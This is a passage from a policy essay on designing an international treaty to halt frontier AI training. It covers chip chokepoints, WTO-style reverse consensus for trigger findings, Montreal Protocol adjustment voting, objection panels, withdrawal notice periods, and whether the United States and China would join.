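These figures are rough. METR (2026) described its confidence intervals as very wide, and had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks. The trends also come from a period when many companies were training at once, so a lone objector might progress more slowly. But it would not need much progress, because a run at the limit that Scher and colleagues propose can take less than a day. Even a one-week review would come too late if the objector could train in the meantime.

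### What makes an AI halt easier

An AI halt would also need the agreement of fewer countries. The Indian Ocean commission has to persuade 29 members, many of which can send out boats. Few countries can train a frontier model, and a halt accepted by the United States and China would cover nearly all of the most capable developers today. This makes negotiation simpler, but the halt would not work if either country opted out.

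The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, using lithography machines from one Dutch supplier, ASML. A few governments could therefore cut off an objector's supply of chips, while cutting off a trawler owner's supply of nets and fuel would be much harder. Large data centres also stay in one place and draw a great deal of power, so inspectors can find them more easily than a fishing vessel that has switched off its transmitter.

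An embargo would take time to work, because the objector would keep the chips it had. Gan found that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthened its catch-up time only from 12 months to 13.3, while halving the rate at which it copied the leader lengthened the time to 14.9 months. During a short halt, good security at the leading laboratories might therefore do more than an embargo to make an objector's exit tolerable, by slowing such copying.

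Stopping may also cost an AI company less than a fishing fleet, because the company can still sell access to its existing models, while a trawler in port earns nothing. Governments could also permit safety research during the halt, so the time would not be wasted. The loss would still be large for a company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres for its next model.

### Closing the exits, and the price

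#### Findings that no member can block

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a voting rule that would suit trigger findings. Under the earlier General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a government that lost a dispute could block the panel's report because adoption required consensus. Since 1995, under a rule called reverse consensus, WTO members have adopted a report unless all of them agree to reject it. Rejection would need the winning government's agreement, so adoption is practically certain.

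In an AI treaty, a technical body could find that a training run had met the trigger, and the halt would begin unless every member voted to reject the finding. The state facing the halt would therefore have no veto. A mistaken finding would be just as hard to stop as a correct one, and rivals may let it stand because it halts a competitor. They would have less reason to do so if the halt applied to them as well.

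The WTO also shows how a veto removed from one decision can survive in another. The dispute settlement body still makes its other decisions by ordinary consensus, which was also required to appoint members of the Appellate Body, which hears appeals. The United States blocked appointments as terms expired, and from 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body no longer had the three members it needed to decide cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*. A government that lost before a panel could then keep the panel's report from taking effect by appealing to a body that could not hear the case. An AI treaty would need to protect its technical body from similar blocking. For example, experts could stay in office until their successors arrived, and the body's budget could continue by default.

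#### Lowering the trigger by vote

Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets the parties make further cuts in the production or consumption of chemicals the treaty already controls, without giving any party an opt-out. They must first try to reach consensus, but can adopt the cuts by a two-thirds vote as a last resort. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the rule that these decisions are "binding on all Parties", so a party that loses the vote has no right to object.

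This has worked in practice. The parties adopted adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and most of them entered into force for every party on 5 August 1996, as the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) records.

Under the original voting rule, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. An amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced that consumption requirement with separate majorities among developing countries covered by special terms and among all other parties. An AI treaty might, like the original rule, require support from states with most of the world's computing capacity. But if one country had more than half of that capacity, it could veto every reduction.

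The procedure is also slow. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting, and an adjustment normally takes effect six months after notification, so a change normally takes at least a year. At METR's estimated rate, the length of the tasks AI can handle would grow sevenfold in that time. Drafters could shorten both periods, or agree in advance on a schedule of falling limits that would not require a meeting, but a schedule based on today's rate of progress may turn out too strict or too lax.

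Adjustments work only within limits that states have already accepted. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. Members of an AI treaty could lower a compute threshold by adjustment, but adding a capability test later would probably need fresh consent. Manufacturers also had substitutes for many ozone-depleting chemicals, which made the cuts easier to accept.

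#### Training stops while the panel decides

If members keep a right to object, the objection should leave the halt in place until a panel has ruled.

A halt that stays in force while an objection is reviewed harms a state whose objection turns out to be right. If B alone has to stop, and wins after the 134 days that Russia's second case took in the South Pacific, its three-month lag behind A will have grown to more than seven months. No panel could restore B's earlier position. If A had to stop as well, both would lose time but B would fall no further behind. Halts that cover every developer above a certain size are therefore fairer than halts that apply only to the laboratory that met the trigger.

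A standing panel would shorten the wait, but the grounds for objection matter as well. A state could be allowed to argue that inspectors had miscounted the computation, identified the wrong data centre or treated the state differently from another in the same position, but not that stopping was against its national interest. These grounds suit a compute trigger, because experts can check a count quickly. They suit a capability trigger less well, because almost any disagreement about a test could pass as a claim of error, and the panel might need months to resolve it.

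#### A halt that needs a decision to end

An AI halt would be safer if it had the same default as the krill trigger level, which stays in force unless members agree to exceed it. But one government could then block a restart to protect a lead, or just to get something in return for its vote.

Agreed conditions for restarting would help, but Finke's comparison shows how hard they are to write. A fixed end date is easy to verify but is little evidence that training has become safe. Progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope is a better guide, but governments would argue over how to measure it. He also considers requiring a period without serious AI incidents, but points out that anyone who wanted the halt to continue could stage an incident.

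The voting rule for lifting the halt could loosen over time, for example from unanimous consent in the first six months to a two-thirds majority after that. One government could then delay a restart but not prevent it indefinitely. The risk is that members tired of the halt would wait for the easier vote.

#### Notice before leaving

A notice period can remove the advantage of leaving first. If B must stay halted for four months after giving notice, and A may restart on the same day as B, then A still leads by three months when training resumes. The halt still ends, but neither side gains from ending it, and the other members have four months to persuade B to stay. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes judging the stability of an AI agreement in a similar way, by how little the first state to defect improves its chance of winning the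 race.

Finke's four-month notice period is fairly short, and he places it at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements. A longer period would give the other parties more time, but might lead a government to ignore the procedure altogether. Russia announced that it was suspending its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, rather than withdrawing. It accused the United States of breaking the treaty.

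A state could also spend its notice period preparing for a fast restart. Scher and colleagues suggest that members might place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left. This would give members a strong reason to stay, but it would require governments to put computers they depend on within reach of foreign police, which few would accept.

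Leaving out the withdrawal clause would not fully prevent states from withdrawing. Finke notes that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties had not foreseen as grounds for withdrawing. He thinks this might apply if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance to build more advanced AI than the members.

### Would the major powers refuse, or leave?

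A sceptic can reply that these remedies solve the wrong problem, because the United States and China would never join a treaty without an exit. Recent diplomacy supports this. After a summit in September 2026, the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and planned a dialogue for November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Neither promised to stop training. On 19 November President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed anything to "control and stifle" the technology (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). He added that his government would not allow this. At the same meeting President Xi called for wider use of AI.

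The reply is hard to dispute as a description of late 2026, but it is a weaker argument for opt-outs. A right to object might bring both countries into a treaty, but the halt would then depend on their agreeing to it again when the trigger was met, which is roughly the situation without a treaty. Their membership could still be useful if they declared their computing capacity and admitted inspectors. But they could accept those duties in a separate agreement and leave the halt to a stricter protocol that fewer states might join. The ozone treaties followed this pattern. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to research but not to binding cuts, which the Montreal Protocol added two years later.

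The major powers would decide whether to join the stricter protocol based on what they think they would gain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that can race towards superintelligence or pause, and allows the harm from losing control of it to exceed the benefit of winning. A government that came to believe the harm would be greater could support a halt out of self-interest. In the model, both countries will accept a pause only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs less than each gains by cooperating. With Gan's illustrative numbers, that condition holds for about 19 months, or nearly 32 if monitoring costs half as much, but never if it costs twice as much. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research extends the pause to about 25 months, because it makes cooperating safer and leaving less attractive. The exact durations mean little, but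 the comparison suggests that cheaper inspections may do more to encourage participation than a right to object.

The threat to leave is real with or without an opt-out. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has twice decided to leave the Paris climate agreement. But a state that withdraws after proper notice loses its right to inspect its rivals and gives them time to prepare. An objector keeps its seat and its access to information while the other members stay bound.

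Drafters could go further and forbid withdrawal during a halt. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a similar rule: a state that has given notice of withdrawal but is involved in an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends. But no state with nuclear weapons has signed that treaty. An AI treaty that the United States and China might sign would probably have to let them leave during a halt after a notice period, and let every other member restart training the same day.
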